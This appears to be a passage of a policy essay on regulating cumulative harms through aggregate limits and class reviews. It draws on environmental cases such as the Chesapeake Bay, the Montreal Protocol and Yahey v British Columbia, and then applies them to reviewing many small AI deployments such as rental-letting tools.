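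Because the duty concerns risk, an inspector does not have to prove that one car wash's detergent killed the fish downstream. Such proof may be impossible when many businesses use the same river. But the duty does not require anyone to add up the detergent from all the car washes, so the river could decline even if every business did everything practicable. Regulators must also enforce the duty against a very large number of people, most of whom will never meet an inspector.

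Nelson gives both laws as examples of design, not as proven successes. New Jersey officials consider the total for only some sources, and Victoria's duty covers every source but not the total.

### Strategic assessment and the Great Barrier Reef

Strategic assessment lets a government consider combined effects before anyone proposes a project. The European Union has required it for many public plans since the early 2000s. *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) describes the main steps.

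The authority writing the plan reports on the current state of the environment and the plan's likely effects, including cumulative ones. It compares reasonable alternatives and consults the public and other authorities. It must take the results into account when it adopts the plan, and monitor the effects afterwards. The authority pays for the assessment, and it can often get information that a private developer can't.

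An authority can take a strategic assessment report into account and still change nothing. Nelson (2025), in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, reports the criticism that strategic assessments sometimes seem to have little influence on decisions. Governments also use them much less often than assessments of single projects.

Nelson thinks the assessment of the Great Barrier Reef did better. The reef suffers from polluted farm runoff, fishing, invasive starfish, damage from boats and warming seas, so no review of a single port or farm could show its overall condition. The Australian and Queensland governments assessed the reef region between 2012 and 2014 and adopted a long-term plan in 2015. Looking back a decade later, she concludes that the assessment significantly influenced measures to improve water quality. Farmers near the reef now face rules on polluted runoff and can get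 incentives to reduce it.

The assessment may not deserve all the credit, because UNESCO was then considering whether to add the reef to its list of endangered heritage sites, which put pressure on both governments. The assessment could also have influenced the measures without making the reef healthier, since governments in Australia can regulate runoff from local farms but have much less control over the warming of the sea.

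Nelson recommends that the law connect strategic assessments to individual approvals so that the assessments get used. Officials who approve a project would have to apply the regional plan, and the government would have to make or revise a plan if a project review revealed worrying cumulative harm.

### Alternatives to a plain exemption

Nelson points out that lawmakers have choices between regulating small activities fully and exempting them.

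A small activity can follow a milder version of the ordinary rule. South Africa usually charges for water by volume, but gives households a basic monthly amount free and charges higher rates for heavy use. Small users stay within the system, so the government could still adjust their terms. The US state of Utah allows restrictions on existing as well as new wells when groundwater is running down, provided the users agree. Users may accept such an agreement more readily than an order, but it depends on enough of them agreeing.

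Nelson warns that some countries have simplified environmental assessment too much, removing public participation and relying on studies that are not thorough enough to prevent cumulative harm.

**Pooled offsets.** An offset is a benefit that makes up for harm done elsewhere. Boat moorings damage seagrass in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, but the damage from one mooring may be barely worth repairing on its own. The park requires permission for moorings and can make payment a condition. It can then pool the payments and carry out a repair large enough to be worthwhile, without boat owners having to organise the work.

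Offsets work only if the benefit replaces what people lost. New seagrass may take years to grow or may die, and an easy payment can discourage people from avoiding the damage. Some losses have no sensible replacement. A fund could pay to correct records that faulty software had spoiled, but paying for better policing in another town would hardly make up for a wrongful arrest.

A government can leave an activity exempt while it finds out how much of it there is. The Seychelles' plan for restoring its shark populations starts by identifying and recording small-scale shark fishers, with further measures to follow in phases. This places little burden on the fishers and avoids restricting them based on a guess. Fishers also learn early that rules may come, so they are less able to complain later that the government has changed its mind. The danger is that officials keep collecting data and never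 reach the next phase.

A government can also leave the activity alone and help the people it affects. The city of Adelaide, for example, helps residents pay for better window glazing to reduce traffic noise in their homes. This brings relief without regulating drivers, but the total noise can keep growing, and people who don't know about the scheme get nothing.

### Christofi's proposal for smart cities

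Christofi's own subject is the "smart city", which uses sensors, data and software to run its services. Most smart cities grow one project at a time. Christofi cites research on Amsterdam, which had 321 initiatives on a wide range of subjects and no central strategy from the municipality. The municipality may run some of the projects in such a city, while transport companies, electricity networks and research groups run others.

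European human rights law lets a public body restrict a right such as privacy if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Christofi imagines a city that installs cameras at busy junctions to count people and detect unusual events. It then adds sensors in parks to see which exercise routes people use, and on buses and at stops to measure crowding. It also fits street lights with noise meters, so that the lights dim or display a message when people are loud at night. Each project has a good purpose and safeguards, such as storing data only briefly, so each may be proportionate. But together they could be used to track people through much of their day, and Christofi argues that the combined restriction may then be disproportionate.

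If each project's benefits outweigh its harm, and benefits and harms both add up across projects, the benefits of all the projects together also outweigh the harm. Her argument works only if harm grows faster than the number of projects, or benefits shrink as projects multiply.

She gives two good reasons to expect the former. The first is that data from different projects can be combined to identify people. Ten sets of data can be paired in 45 ways, and 321 sets in 51,360. Not every initiative in Amsterdam collects personal data, and most pairs would reveal nothing, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of projects. The second is that people may behave differently once they feel watched wherever they go. Someone who wants to avoid a monitored square can use another, but not once every square has sensors. People might then stay away from protests or speak less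 freely, so a loss of privacy would also weaken other rights.

Christofi makes a similar argument about public services. A job centre may use software to decide who gets training, while a benefits office uses other software to look for fraud. Each office can defend its system as a way to save money. If both systems are biased against the same poor or immigrant families, the combined disadvantage is harder to justify.

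Existing assessments are unlikely to reveal risks that are small one by one and large together. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an assessment of risky uses of personal data, but Christofi found no duty in it, or in regulators' guidance, to consider how a project interacts with others. Organisations don't have to publish these assessments either, so outsiders can't add up the risks they identify. Courts may also decline to consider future uses, as the Court of Appeal did when a man challenged a British police trial of facial recognition and the possible later uses were hypothetical.

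Christofi therefore adapts strategic assessment to rights. Her recommendations amount to the following process.

1. The city lists the projects that are running or planned, to establish a baseline.
2. The bodies responsible publish the assessments they have already made of single projects.
3. The city asks residents how the projects affect them. Researchers in Belgium have done this by walking with groups of residents past the sensors and cameras in their streets and discussing each one.
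4. Before adopting a smart-city strategy, the city assesses the combined effects on rights and says how it will reduce them. A local rule makes this step compulsory.
5. One authority, probably the municipality, leads the work. It asks other public bodies for information and consults specialists such as data protection authorities and equality bodies.

The municipality would bear most of the cost, though it could reuse existing assessments. It could change its own strategy and projects. It would have less power over a national agency or an electricity company, and Christofi suggests only that it ask them for input.

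The baseline would also be hard to set. Researchers found that some people in Amsterdam felt highly visible and spoke of this with fear or sadness, but nobody knew whether they avoided public places as a result. To know when monitoring had become excessive, a city would need to measure such behaviour over several years.

The closest practical steps Christofi describes are attempts at the first stage. Since 2021, Amsterdam has required organisations to report sensors that collect data in public places. New York set up a task force to examine the city's use of automated decisions, which Christofi calls a hopeful example. But its members complained in 2019 that the city had not given them a list of the systems it used, which shows that a review body needs the power to demand information.

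### When class review changes decisions

Reviewing small harms doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. The law professor Dave Owen studied this under the US Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to designate "critical habitat" for protected species. In principle, designation should help most against small harms, such as paving a little more of the land that drains into a stream. Owen collected more than 4,000 documents to see whether it did. Eric Biber, who reviewed the work for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, reports that designation seemed to make little difference to decisions, even when a project would clearly do small but meaningful damage to habitat. Officials did try to limit small harms in other ways, so indifference alone doesn't explain the failure.

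The most important feature of a class review is whether its finding about the total changes what happens to the next application. When an English council declares an area full, the presumption shifts against new licences, and New Jersey must refuse certain facilities. By contrast, an authority that must only "take into account" a strategic assessment can carry on as before. The Corps' district engineers can restrict a class permit, but the permits continue unless they choose to act.

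The class must also be narrow enough for its members to do similar harm. A single national judgement about mooring buoys is reasonable because buoys are much alike. It is less convincing for pipelines, whose effects depend heavily on the river and the number of crossings. A broad class saves more work, but its average harm is a poor guide to the harm done by its worst members. Officials can still save that work by moving unusual cases to individual review, provided they learn about those cases in time.

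Officials also need to know how often people use a permit. If people sent a short notice after finishing the work, officials could count the uses without delaying anyone.

When permissions expire regularly, officials can change thousands of them in one decision without singling out the latest applicant. Renewal can become routine, though, and is most likely to change something if officials compare the old forecast with actual use and with the present condition of the river or neighbourhood. The public should be able to comment on that comparison, since a decision about the whole class may be their only chance. Nelson argues that the loss of public comment on individual projects is a reason to review the class more often.

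All of these procedures still leave officials to decide how much harm is too much. The Clean Water Act sets the limit at "minimal" harm, and Corps staff are supposed to act when they believe an area is approaching that limit. Without a number, that belief is hard for them to defend if the next applicant challenges it.

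## Putting a limit on the total

An aggregate limit caps the combined effect of all sources, whereas an ordinary permit limits only the source it covers. Under an aggregate limit, an official can refuse another boat ramp by showing that the existing ramps already put as much strain on the river as it can take, without having to argue that the new ramp itself would ruin the river.

Many other rules for small sources weaken as the sources multiply. If a law makes every factory fit the same filter and the number of factories doubles, the pollution roughly doubles too. A rule that sets an acceptable level of air or water quality works better, as Nelson explains, because it requires more from each polluter as the number of polluters grows. It may also cost more to enforce, because somebody has to monitor the air all year, while an inspector can confirm in one visit that a factory has a filter.

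### From a valued component to a number

Officials start by choosing the valued component and an indicator, a measurable quantity that tracks the component's condition. For a lake whose fish are dying, the indicator might be the amount of phosphorus entering it each year. Phosphorus feeds algae, and bacteria use up the water's oxygen as the algae decay. Some valued components have no obvious indicator. Nelson gives biodiversity as an example of something whose importance is hard to quantify.

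Officials then set a baseline, usually the condition in a particular year. The wording of the goal matters a lot. Suppose people expect a forest to shrink by 2% a year, and the law requires "no net loss" compared with that trend. A developer who leaves the trend unchanged has obeyed the law, yet after twenty years a third of the forest is gone. Nelson warns that such a goal can lock in the decline.

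The limit is the highest load the component can bear, minus a safety margin for errors in the science. Setting it is partly a choice, since water clean enough for boating may not be clean enough for trout. Officials divide this load among the sources and, where they have the power, write each source's share into its permit. They then monitor both the sources and the lake, because the lake may fail to recover even if every source keeps to its share.

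If that happens, they have to adjust the limit or the shares. But Nelson cautions that if officials can easily accept worse conditions, especially one project at a time, the baseline starts to shift again.

### A water pollution budget

American law has a standard form for this calculation. When a lake or river fails its water quality standards despite ordinary permits, the Clean Water Act requires a "total maximum daily load", in effect a pollution budget:

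total load = permitted sources + diffuse sources + margin of safety.

Permitted sources, such as sewage works and factories, mostly discharge through a pipe, while diffuse sources, such as fields and gardens, have no single outlet. The budget also has to include natural sources.

A hypothetical lake can take 10,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year but now receives 14,000. Officials reserve a tenth of the limit, or 1,000 kilograms, as a margin of safety. Another 1,000 wash in from the surrounding forest, which nobody can reduce. That leaves 8,000 for all other sources, which now release 13,000. The two sewage works can cut their combined release to 2,000 with equipment already on the market, so officials allot them that amount and leave 6,000 for farms and streets.

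| Source | Load now (kg a year) | Share of the limit (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Two sewage works | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Farms and streets | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Forest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Margin of safety | – | 1,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 10,000 |

The works' shares become binding limits in their permits. Federal law requires no such permit for ordinary farm runoff, so the farms' share is only a target, which the state has to pursue with its own laws, subsidies or persuasion.

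If the works comply and the farms do nothing, the lake receives 2,000 + 7,000 + 1,000 = 10,000 kilograms, which is exactly the limit. If the runoff grows by 10%, the load rises to 10,700 kilograms and exceeds the limit, even though both works have obeyed their permits. Tighter permits can offset only a limited amount of runoff. If farms and streets had started at 10,000 kilograms, the lake would have been over its limit even with both works closed.

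Under a limit on the total, a brewery that wants to discharge another 200 kilograms has to find somebody who will discharge 200 kilograms less, unless officials have set aside a reserve for growth. Whether 200 kilograms is a small amount matters in an ordinary review, but it doesn't matter much here.

### The Chesapeake Bay

The largest American budget of this kind covers the Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast. Land in six states and Washington, D.C. drains into the bay, and more than 18 million people live on that land. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms and towns feed algae, which can create "dead zones" with too little oxygen for fish. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on the nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment entering the bay each year. All the measures needed to meet those limits were supposed to be in place by 2025.

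They were not. According to model estimates in the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*, nitrogen fell from 297.1 million pounds in 2009 to 252.7 million in 2025, against a goal of 219.5 million. The share of the required cut is therefore

(297.1 − 252.7) ÷ (297.1 − 219.5) = 44.4 ÷ 77.6 ≈ 57%.

The region achieved 90% of the cut in phosphorus and all of the cut in sediment.

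Sewage treatment plants account for 64% of the fall in nitrogen, or about 28 million pounds. Each plant has a permit, an outlet where inspectors can take samples, and an operator who can install known equipment. Some states also helped pay for the upgrades.

Farms are the largest remaining source of nutrient pollution in the Chesapeake Bay. *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2023), an independent review by the Chesapeake Bay Program's Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee, found that a decade of work on diffuse sources had cut nitrogen by only 3 million pounds a year, when the budget required tens of millions. Most programmes offer to pay part of the cost of voluntary measures. Farmers sensibly choose those that also improve their soil, which may do little to keep nitrogen out of rivers. Where livestock numbers have grown, farmers also bring in more feed, and much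 of its nitrogen and phosphorus stays behind in manure.

Even the modest estimates for farms may be too optimistic, because the programme counts the measures that farmers adopt and assumes how well each one works. According to its models, the phosphorus goal is nearly met, but measurements at river stations provide limited evidence that concentrations have fallen. *The Nonpoint Source Challenge* suggests that gaps like this may arise because old nutrients still in the ground are delaying the benefit, or because the measures work less well than people assumed.

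Progress on diffuse sources has since improved, and they accounted for the largest cuts in nitrogen and phosphorus between 2020 and 2025. Maryland reports reaching 99% of its own nitrogen goal. But the region as a whole made no visible gain in the final year. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Watershed Implementation Plans* had put progress on nitrogen at 59% in 2024, though changes in the model or the data could explain the small difference between that figure and the one for 2025.

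People disagree about whether more money would help. Virginia recently announced a record $304 million for its scheme to share the cost of farm measures. Stephenson, Shabman and colleagues argue that the design of farm pollution policy, not a shortage of funds, has held back progress. The Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee also doubts that spending more on the same programmes would be enough.

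The bay has recovered slowly. About 27% of its area met water quality standards in 1985, and the share reached the mid-30s by 2020. It was 29.4% for 2021 to 2023, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Chesapeake Bay sees nutrient drop water quality steady* (2025). A separate report card is more encouraging, giving the bay a C+ in 2026, its highest grade in four decades, according to Spiegel's *Chesapeake Bay gets its best grade in 40 years* (2026). Recovery has been slow partly because warmer water, which the budget does not control, has cancelled roughly 6% to 34% of the improvement from nitrogen cuts.

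The region had already missed deadlines in 2000 and 2010 (Blankenship, 2023, *Chesapeake Bay cleanup faces difficult trade offs with agriculture*). Under the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay Watershed Agreement* (2025), the states will work towards the present targets until 2030, revise them by the end of that year and meet the new ones by 2040. The agreement is voluntary by its own terms. The marine scientist Don Boesch said the goals were mostly similar, with more time to reach them (Inside Climate News, *After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline*).

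Federal support has also become less certain. Willis reported in September that President Trump had revoked the 2009 order that organised the federal side of the clean-up (Willis, 2026, *Trump rescinds Obama-era order that overhauled Chesapeake Bay cleanup*). By November, federal regulators were saying that they would not back out (Willis, 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*).

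### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

Sulphur dioxide causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage people's lungs. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. The 110 plants with the worst emissions records came under the scheme in 1995, and nearly all other sizeable fossil-fuel plants followed in 2000.

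The government issued allowances, each good for one ton of emissions, and gave most of them to existing plants according to how much fuel they had burned. Meters in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. At the end of each year, every plant had to hand over one allowance for each ton it had emitted. A plant that ran short paid an automatic fine and lost allowances from the following year. Plants could sell or save any spare allowances.

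Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, well below the cap, and nearly every plant complied. The cap caused only part of this drop. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming much cheaper to transport, so some plants would have switched to it anyway. Other air pollution rules and cheap natural gas contributed to the later reductions.

Trading also moved pollution around. In 2018 the economist Ron Chan and colleagues compared the scheme's results for 2002 with what would have happened if each plant had kept to its own allowances. They estimated that trading increased the damage to health by over $2 billion a year, because more of the sulphur came from plants upwind of large populations. Every ton counted equally toward the cap, although a ton does more harm when more people live downwind. By most estimates the scheme still did far more good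 than harm, because total emissions fell so much.

### Limiting production instead of use

By the 1980s, people around the world owned vast numbers of refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A single spray can did no measurable harm, and no government could have inspected every product. But a fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the market.

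The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, therefore limits each country's production and consumption of the gases. It defines consumption as

production + imports − exports,

so governments can calculate it from company and customs records without knowing who owns a refrigerator. Because some gases destroy more ozone than others, the treaty multiplies each quantity by the gas's ozone-depleting potential before adding them up. A tonne of one of the halons, which people used in fire extinguishers, counts as much as ten tonnes of the commonest CFCs.

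The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer and substitutes appeared, governments tightened it to require a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones, which also received money from a common fund. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the substances they agreed to phase out. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

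A limit on production doesn't reach what people have already bought, so old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak CFCs. Producers can also secretly break the limit. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Researchers discovered the fraud only because they were measuring the atmosphere.

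Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with gases that don't damage the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. In 2016 governments had to extend the Montreal Protocol to cover those gases too.

### A shared limit for pesticides

Organophosphates are insecticides that block an enzyme nerves need to work. For decades, American regulators decided separately how much of each could safely remain on food. Someone who ate an apple with permitted traces of three of them might absorb too much in total. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 therefore required the EPA to consider the combined risk of all pesticides that poison people in the same way.

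The agency began with about thirty organophosphates. It chose one as a reference, measured how strong the others were relative to it, and converted every dose into an equivalent dose of the reference chemical. It then added these doses together, and generally wanted the total to be no more than one hundredth of the amount that has a small effect on rats' brains.

Suppose the amount with a small effect is 80 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and a child takes in three pesticides in a day.

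| Pesticide | Dose | Strength compared with the reference | Equivalent dose | Margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 267 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 267 |
| Together | | | 1.0 | 80 |

The pesticides fail as a group even though each passes comfortably alone. The calculation adds doses rather than effects, as the researchers who exposed minnows to several hormones did. This is valid in both cases because the chemicals act in a similar way.

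The EPA published its main assessment in 2002 and an update in 2006. By then, its agreements with manufacturers had ended nearly all household use of two common organophosphates, chlorpyrifos and diazinon, and it had restricted others on particular crops. It concluded that the remaining uses, taken together, were safe. According to the EPA, American use of organophosphate insecticides fell from about 70 million pounds in 2000 to 20 million in 2012. The joint assessment explains only part of the fall, because farmers were also switching to newer products, some of which have since raised concerns about bees.

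The work took ten years for one family of chemicals, and disputes continued afterwards. The EPA withdrew permission for chlorpyrifos on food in 2021, and a court overturned that decision in 2023. Speakers at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025) mostly agreed that joint assessment is needed. But the law professor William Boyd warned that adding it to the existing detailed studies could make regulation even slower. He suggested assessing whole classes of chemicals with generic methods, and imposing the first restrictions on the basis of simple signs of hazard.

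### Yahey v British Columbia

A limit can also exist in law before anyone has put a number on it. The Blueberry River First Nations live in north-eastern British Columbia, Canada. Under Treaty 8, which their ancestors joined in 1900, they may hunt, fish and trap as before, except on land that the government "takes up" for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. The province later approved thousands of wells, roads, pipelines and logging areas there, mostly one at a time.

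In *Yahey v British Columbia*, the First Nations argued that these approvals had together broken the treaty. They didn't need to show that any single approval was unlawful. Their claimed territory covered about 38,000 square kilometres, and by the time of the trial, 85% of it lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. The province replied that it would breach the treaty only if no meaningful right to hunt or trap remained.

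In June 2021 the judge, Emily Burke, rejected that test. She held that the province had breached the treaty because the combined development had significantly diminished the First Nations' ability to live as the treaty had promised. She also found that the province had no adequate way to account for cumulative effects when it issued permits. She barred the province from authorising more activities that would add to the breach, but suspended the ban for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal.

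Their agreement of January 2023 applies the ruling by limiting new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year while the parties plan for the longer term. It also reduces logging, keeps new industry out of large areas and provides $200 million for restoring land. A company can no longer defend a well simply by saying that it is small, because even a small well uses part of the 750 hectares.

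The annual cap, about 0.02% of the territory, limits how fast disturbance grows but not how much there is, so the total can keep rising unless restoration outpaces it. A new road also drives animals away from land well beyond its edge, which a count of cleared hectares leaves out. Despite the agreement, the First Nations went back to court in 2024 over the province's plan for gas development in the Gundy area. Duncan's First Nation has brought a similar claim against Alberta.

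### Who loses when people share a limit

Someone has to decide who may use the permitted total, and every rule for doing so leaves somebody worse off.

**First come, first served** is the easiest rule to run, because officials simply approve applications until they reach the limit. Later applicants get nothing, however useful their projects might be. If people expect a limit, the rule also encourages them to apply before they need to. Priority usually goes to whoever first held a permit, who may not be the first to have used the resource. The Blueberry River people had hunted on their land for generations before the first well was drilled, but hunting didn't appear on any list of approved projects.

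**Equal percentage cuts** look fair and single nobody out, so existing users often accept them, but they put users who acted early at a disadvantage. Suppose one sewage works halved its pollution ten years ago and its neighbour did nothing. If both must now cut by half, the neighbour can still use the cheapest options, which the first works has already used up. Officials can reduce this disadvantage by measuring the cuts from an earlier year, if they have reliable records.

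An auction makes everyone pay for what they use, including polluters who used to pay nothing, and the money can go to the public. Small firms with little cash may lose to larger rivals, and customers may face higher prices. Most sulphur dioxide allowances were free, which won over existing power companies, but new plants generally had to buy allowances from them.

The cheapest way to meet a limit is to have the deepest cuts where they cost least. Return to the two sewage works on the lake, which each release 3,000 kilograms and must together cut 4,000. Cuts cost $20 a kilogram at the first works, which can remove at most 2,700, and $50 a kilogram at the second. With equal cuts of 2,000 each, the bill is

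2,000 × $20 + 2,000 × $50 = $140,000.

If the first works cuts 2,700 and the second 1,300, it is

2,700 × $20 + 1,300 × $50 = $119,000.

Officials can get this result without knowing these costs by giving each works 1,000 allowances and letting the two trade. The first sells its spare 700. If the price is $35 per allowance, each works ends up $10,500 better off than with equal cuts. People who swim near the second works lose out, because it now releases 1,700 kilograms instead of 1,000. Officials can protect them with a separate limit for that part of the lake, though this reduces the savings.

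Trading also depends on a supply of offsets. Nelson points out that these may run short, in which case the law needs rules on who gets access to them. Otherwise the companies that move first or pay most may take them all.

Governments often mix these rules to get agreement. The Montreal Protocol ended CFC production everywhere but gave poorer countries more time and financial help, because they had done little to cause the problem and would have found an immediate ban expensive.

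### What the successful limits have in common

The clearest successes had a quantity that officials could measure, relatively few points of control, and a binding rule that tied each permit to the total. The table compares the records, with the Chesapeake's treatment plants and farms listed separately.

| Limit | What officials measure | Who has to comply | Binding link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
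| Sulphur dioxide | Tons from each chimney | Large power plants | One allowance for every ton | Emissions down by about two-thirds from 1990 to 2010 |
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade | Governments, through a few producers and importers | National limits under a treaty | About 99% phased out |
| Organophosphates | Combined dose, adjusted for strength | Manufacturers | Approval of each product and use | Use down by about 70% from 2000 to 2012, partly for other reasons |
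| Chesapeake, treatment plants | Discharge from each plant | Several hundred large plants | A number in each permit | 64% of the fall in nitrogen since 2009 |
| Chesapeake, farms | Mostly estimates from models | Tens of thousands of farms | Weak, since most measures are voluntary | Slow until about 2020, faster since |
| Blueberry River | Hectares of new disturbance | Companies that need provincial permits | An annual cap since 2023 | Too early to judge |

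The contrast within the Chesapeake is the most useful, because treatment plants and farms came under the same budget and deadline for the same water. But it isn't a clean test, because the plants also had proven equipment to buy and public money to help buy it. If every farm could have solved its problem by installing one machine at the state's expense, the difference might have been much smaller.

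Cheap alternatives may also explain part of the other successes. Power companies could switch to low-sulphur coal, chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs within a few years, and farmers could buy other insecticides. A limit can speed up the search for an alternative, but nobody has found one for manure. Because the successful cases had alternatives, it is hard to say how much of the success came from having few points of control.

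Before 2021, British Columbia had only two of these features. It could count every well and road, and companies needed its permission to build them, but no one had set a total to tie the permits to, so the damage accumulated. Newfoundland's cod fishery had all three features and still collapsed. Canada set an annual quota, licensed the boats and recorded what they landed. In 1989 scientists realised that they had badly overestimated the stock and advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000. It had to close the fishery in 1992. In the first years of the European Union's carbon market, governments likewise issued more permits than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero. Good measurement and binding permits can't make up for a limit that is too high, and the people whom a lower limit would hurt have a strong reason to press for a higher one.

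Where sources are numerous and hard to measure, regulators can sometimes find an easier place to intervene. In the 1980s Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. banned phosphates in laundry detergent, which kept that phosphorus out of the sewage without household inspections. Farm pollution offers fewer such opportunities because crops need nitrogen and phosphorus, so governments could not phase out fertiliser as they did CFCs. The Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee suggests concentrating on the fields that lose the most nutrients and paying for measured reductions rather than for each practice adopted. It adds that some new legal requirements may be necessary, and that these need not cost farmers too much if they can choose how to comply and receive financial help.

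## Designing aggregate review for AI

Where pollution limits worked, officials could measure the total and companies had to respond when it grew too large. No government has created a similar arrangement for AI deployments, but most of the parts exist in environmental law, banking supervision and, to some extent, AI law.

Nelson divides the government's work into four functions: conceptualisation (defining what it is protecting), information (finding out what is happening to it), regulatory intervention (stepping in when the harm is too great) and coordination (getting the various authorities to do all this together). She warns that the effort can fail if the law leaves out one function. For example, officials may know exactly how fast a river is declining and still lose it because none of them has the power to intervene. *What can law offer the challenge of cumulative effects?*, Hamman's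 (2025) review of her book, suggests that coordination may be the most important function.

### Defining what to protect

Nelson cites the story of a parent who settles a fight over an orange by cutting it in half. One child eats the flesh and throws away the peel, and the other does the opposite. If the parent had asked what they wanted, each could have had twice as much.

When authorities review AI tools for letting homes, a housing department may care about how long people take to find a home, an equality body about whether some ethnic groups take longer, and a data protection authority about what the tools record. If they all say they are protecting "tenants" and each collects its own figures, nobody can combine the results.

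A regulator could define a review by type of product, such as tools for letting homes. This makes it clear which companies have to take part, but it leaves out other software that affects the same people, such as credit checks. The regulator could instead start from the valued component, meaning the thing to be protected, which here is fair access to rented homes. This brings in every source of risk to that access but makes the review larger. The area in which people look for homes is a reasonable geographic scope, because a problem can seem hopeless across a whole country and is easy to dismiss on a single street.

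AI harms of different kinds cannot be added into a single total. An hour wasted on a bad chatbot, a leaked phone number and a wrongful refusal of a home have no common unit, and any exchange rate between them would be arbitrary. But a review can still take one valued component at a time, much as the Montreal Protocol could combine different gases because they all destroyed ozone. The measures of exposure to AI that Šucha proposes would belong in a separate review, about attention or judgement.

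Officials also have to decide how much total harm is too much. Nelson stresses that science can guide this choice but can't make it, so officials should publish their reasons. They should set the limit before the test results arrive, or whoever dislikes the results will argue for a different one. Governments have set such limits for lakes and pesticides, but none of the main AI laws sets a tolerable total for any harm, so for AI this is still only a proposal.

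### Finding out enough to decide

Hamman highlights Nelson's view that laws should be "information-making" as well as "information-taking". Nelson adds that officials don't need to know everything, only enough to carry out the other functions. The suppliers' lists of customers and base models are enough for a first look at the letting tools. Testing can wait until these lists give some cause for concern.

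Recent evidence from finance suggests that it is better to ask suppliers about AI systems than deployers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77% for the systems they had built, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

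Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. Small risks would build up among the other 93%, which get less attention. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer, so a regulator who sampled firms at random could miss most of the systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) notes the regulators' caution that the results describe only the firms that took part.

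The Bank of England repeats this survey every two years, so regulators have already tried regular counting for AI in finance. Requiring suppliers of ordinary, low-risk tools to list their customers and base models is still only a proposal. If several authorities want the lists, they should agree on one format to avoid duplicating work. When mining companies in Australia's Bowen Basin began cooperating on water monitoring, they found 100 duplicated monitoring points.

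### Choosing a point of control

The model developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, and there are few developers to supervise. The EU's AI Act already regulates them. But a developer may never see a fault that appears only after a supplier has adapted the model.

Suppliers of finished tools know their customers and can test the product that ranks applicants. Five of them can reach all 400 letting agencies. Suppliers usually can't rebuild the base model, so they may have to work around a fault with new instructions, extra training or a different model.

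Many deployments can reach the public through one platform, such as a website on which all the agencies advertise. If enquiries pass through the site, its owner may be the only company able to see that ten agencies have ignored the same person, though this raises the same privacy concerns as any other list of unsuccessful applicants. Platforms can also act fast. The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes how Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned all answers generated with ChatGPT after it appeared. The answers often looked reliable but were wrong, and people could produce too many for the forum to check one by one. A single wrong answer would have done little harm, so the ban addressed their combined effect. Stack Overflow made the decision privately, and no public authority had to justify it.

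Deployers control what happens after the tool produces its ranking. Each letting agency decides how far down the list its staff will phone, so some remedies have to apply to agencies. But an agency can't see other agencies' decisions, and inspecting 400 agencies is expensive.

A common complaint is that small firms would pay for a fault they share but did not cause. Nelson describes an ethical approach that helps address this. It assigns responsibility for a collective harm in proportion to each contributor's ability to avoid it, regardless of intent, provided that contributors know this beforehand and can change. On this view, the developer or supplier should pay to correct the model, and the agency should pay only for what its own staff do. Suppliers may pass the cost on, but one correction shared among 80 customers should be much cheaper than 80 separate assessments.

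A sector regulator, such as a housing or banking authority, can make rules for several of these companies at once and knows what harm looks like in its field, but it will see less of what happens elsewhere. A model that makes errors in screening tenants may also make errors in screening job applicants, and a housing authority would have no reason to notice the hiring errors.

### Critical third parties in finance

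Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers that many firms share. They do so because a failure at one supplier could affect many firms or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* gives an example from October 2025, when a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms.

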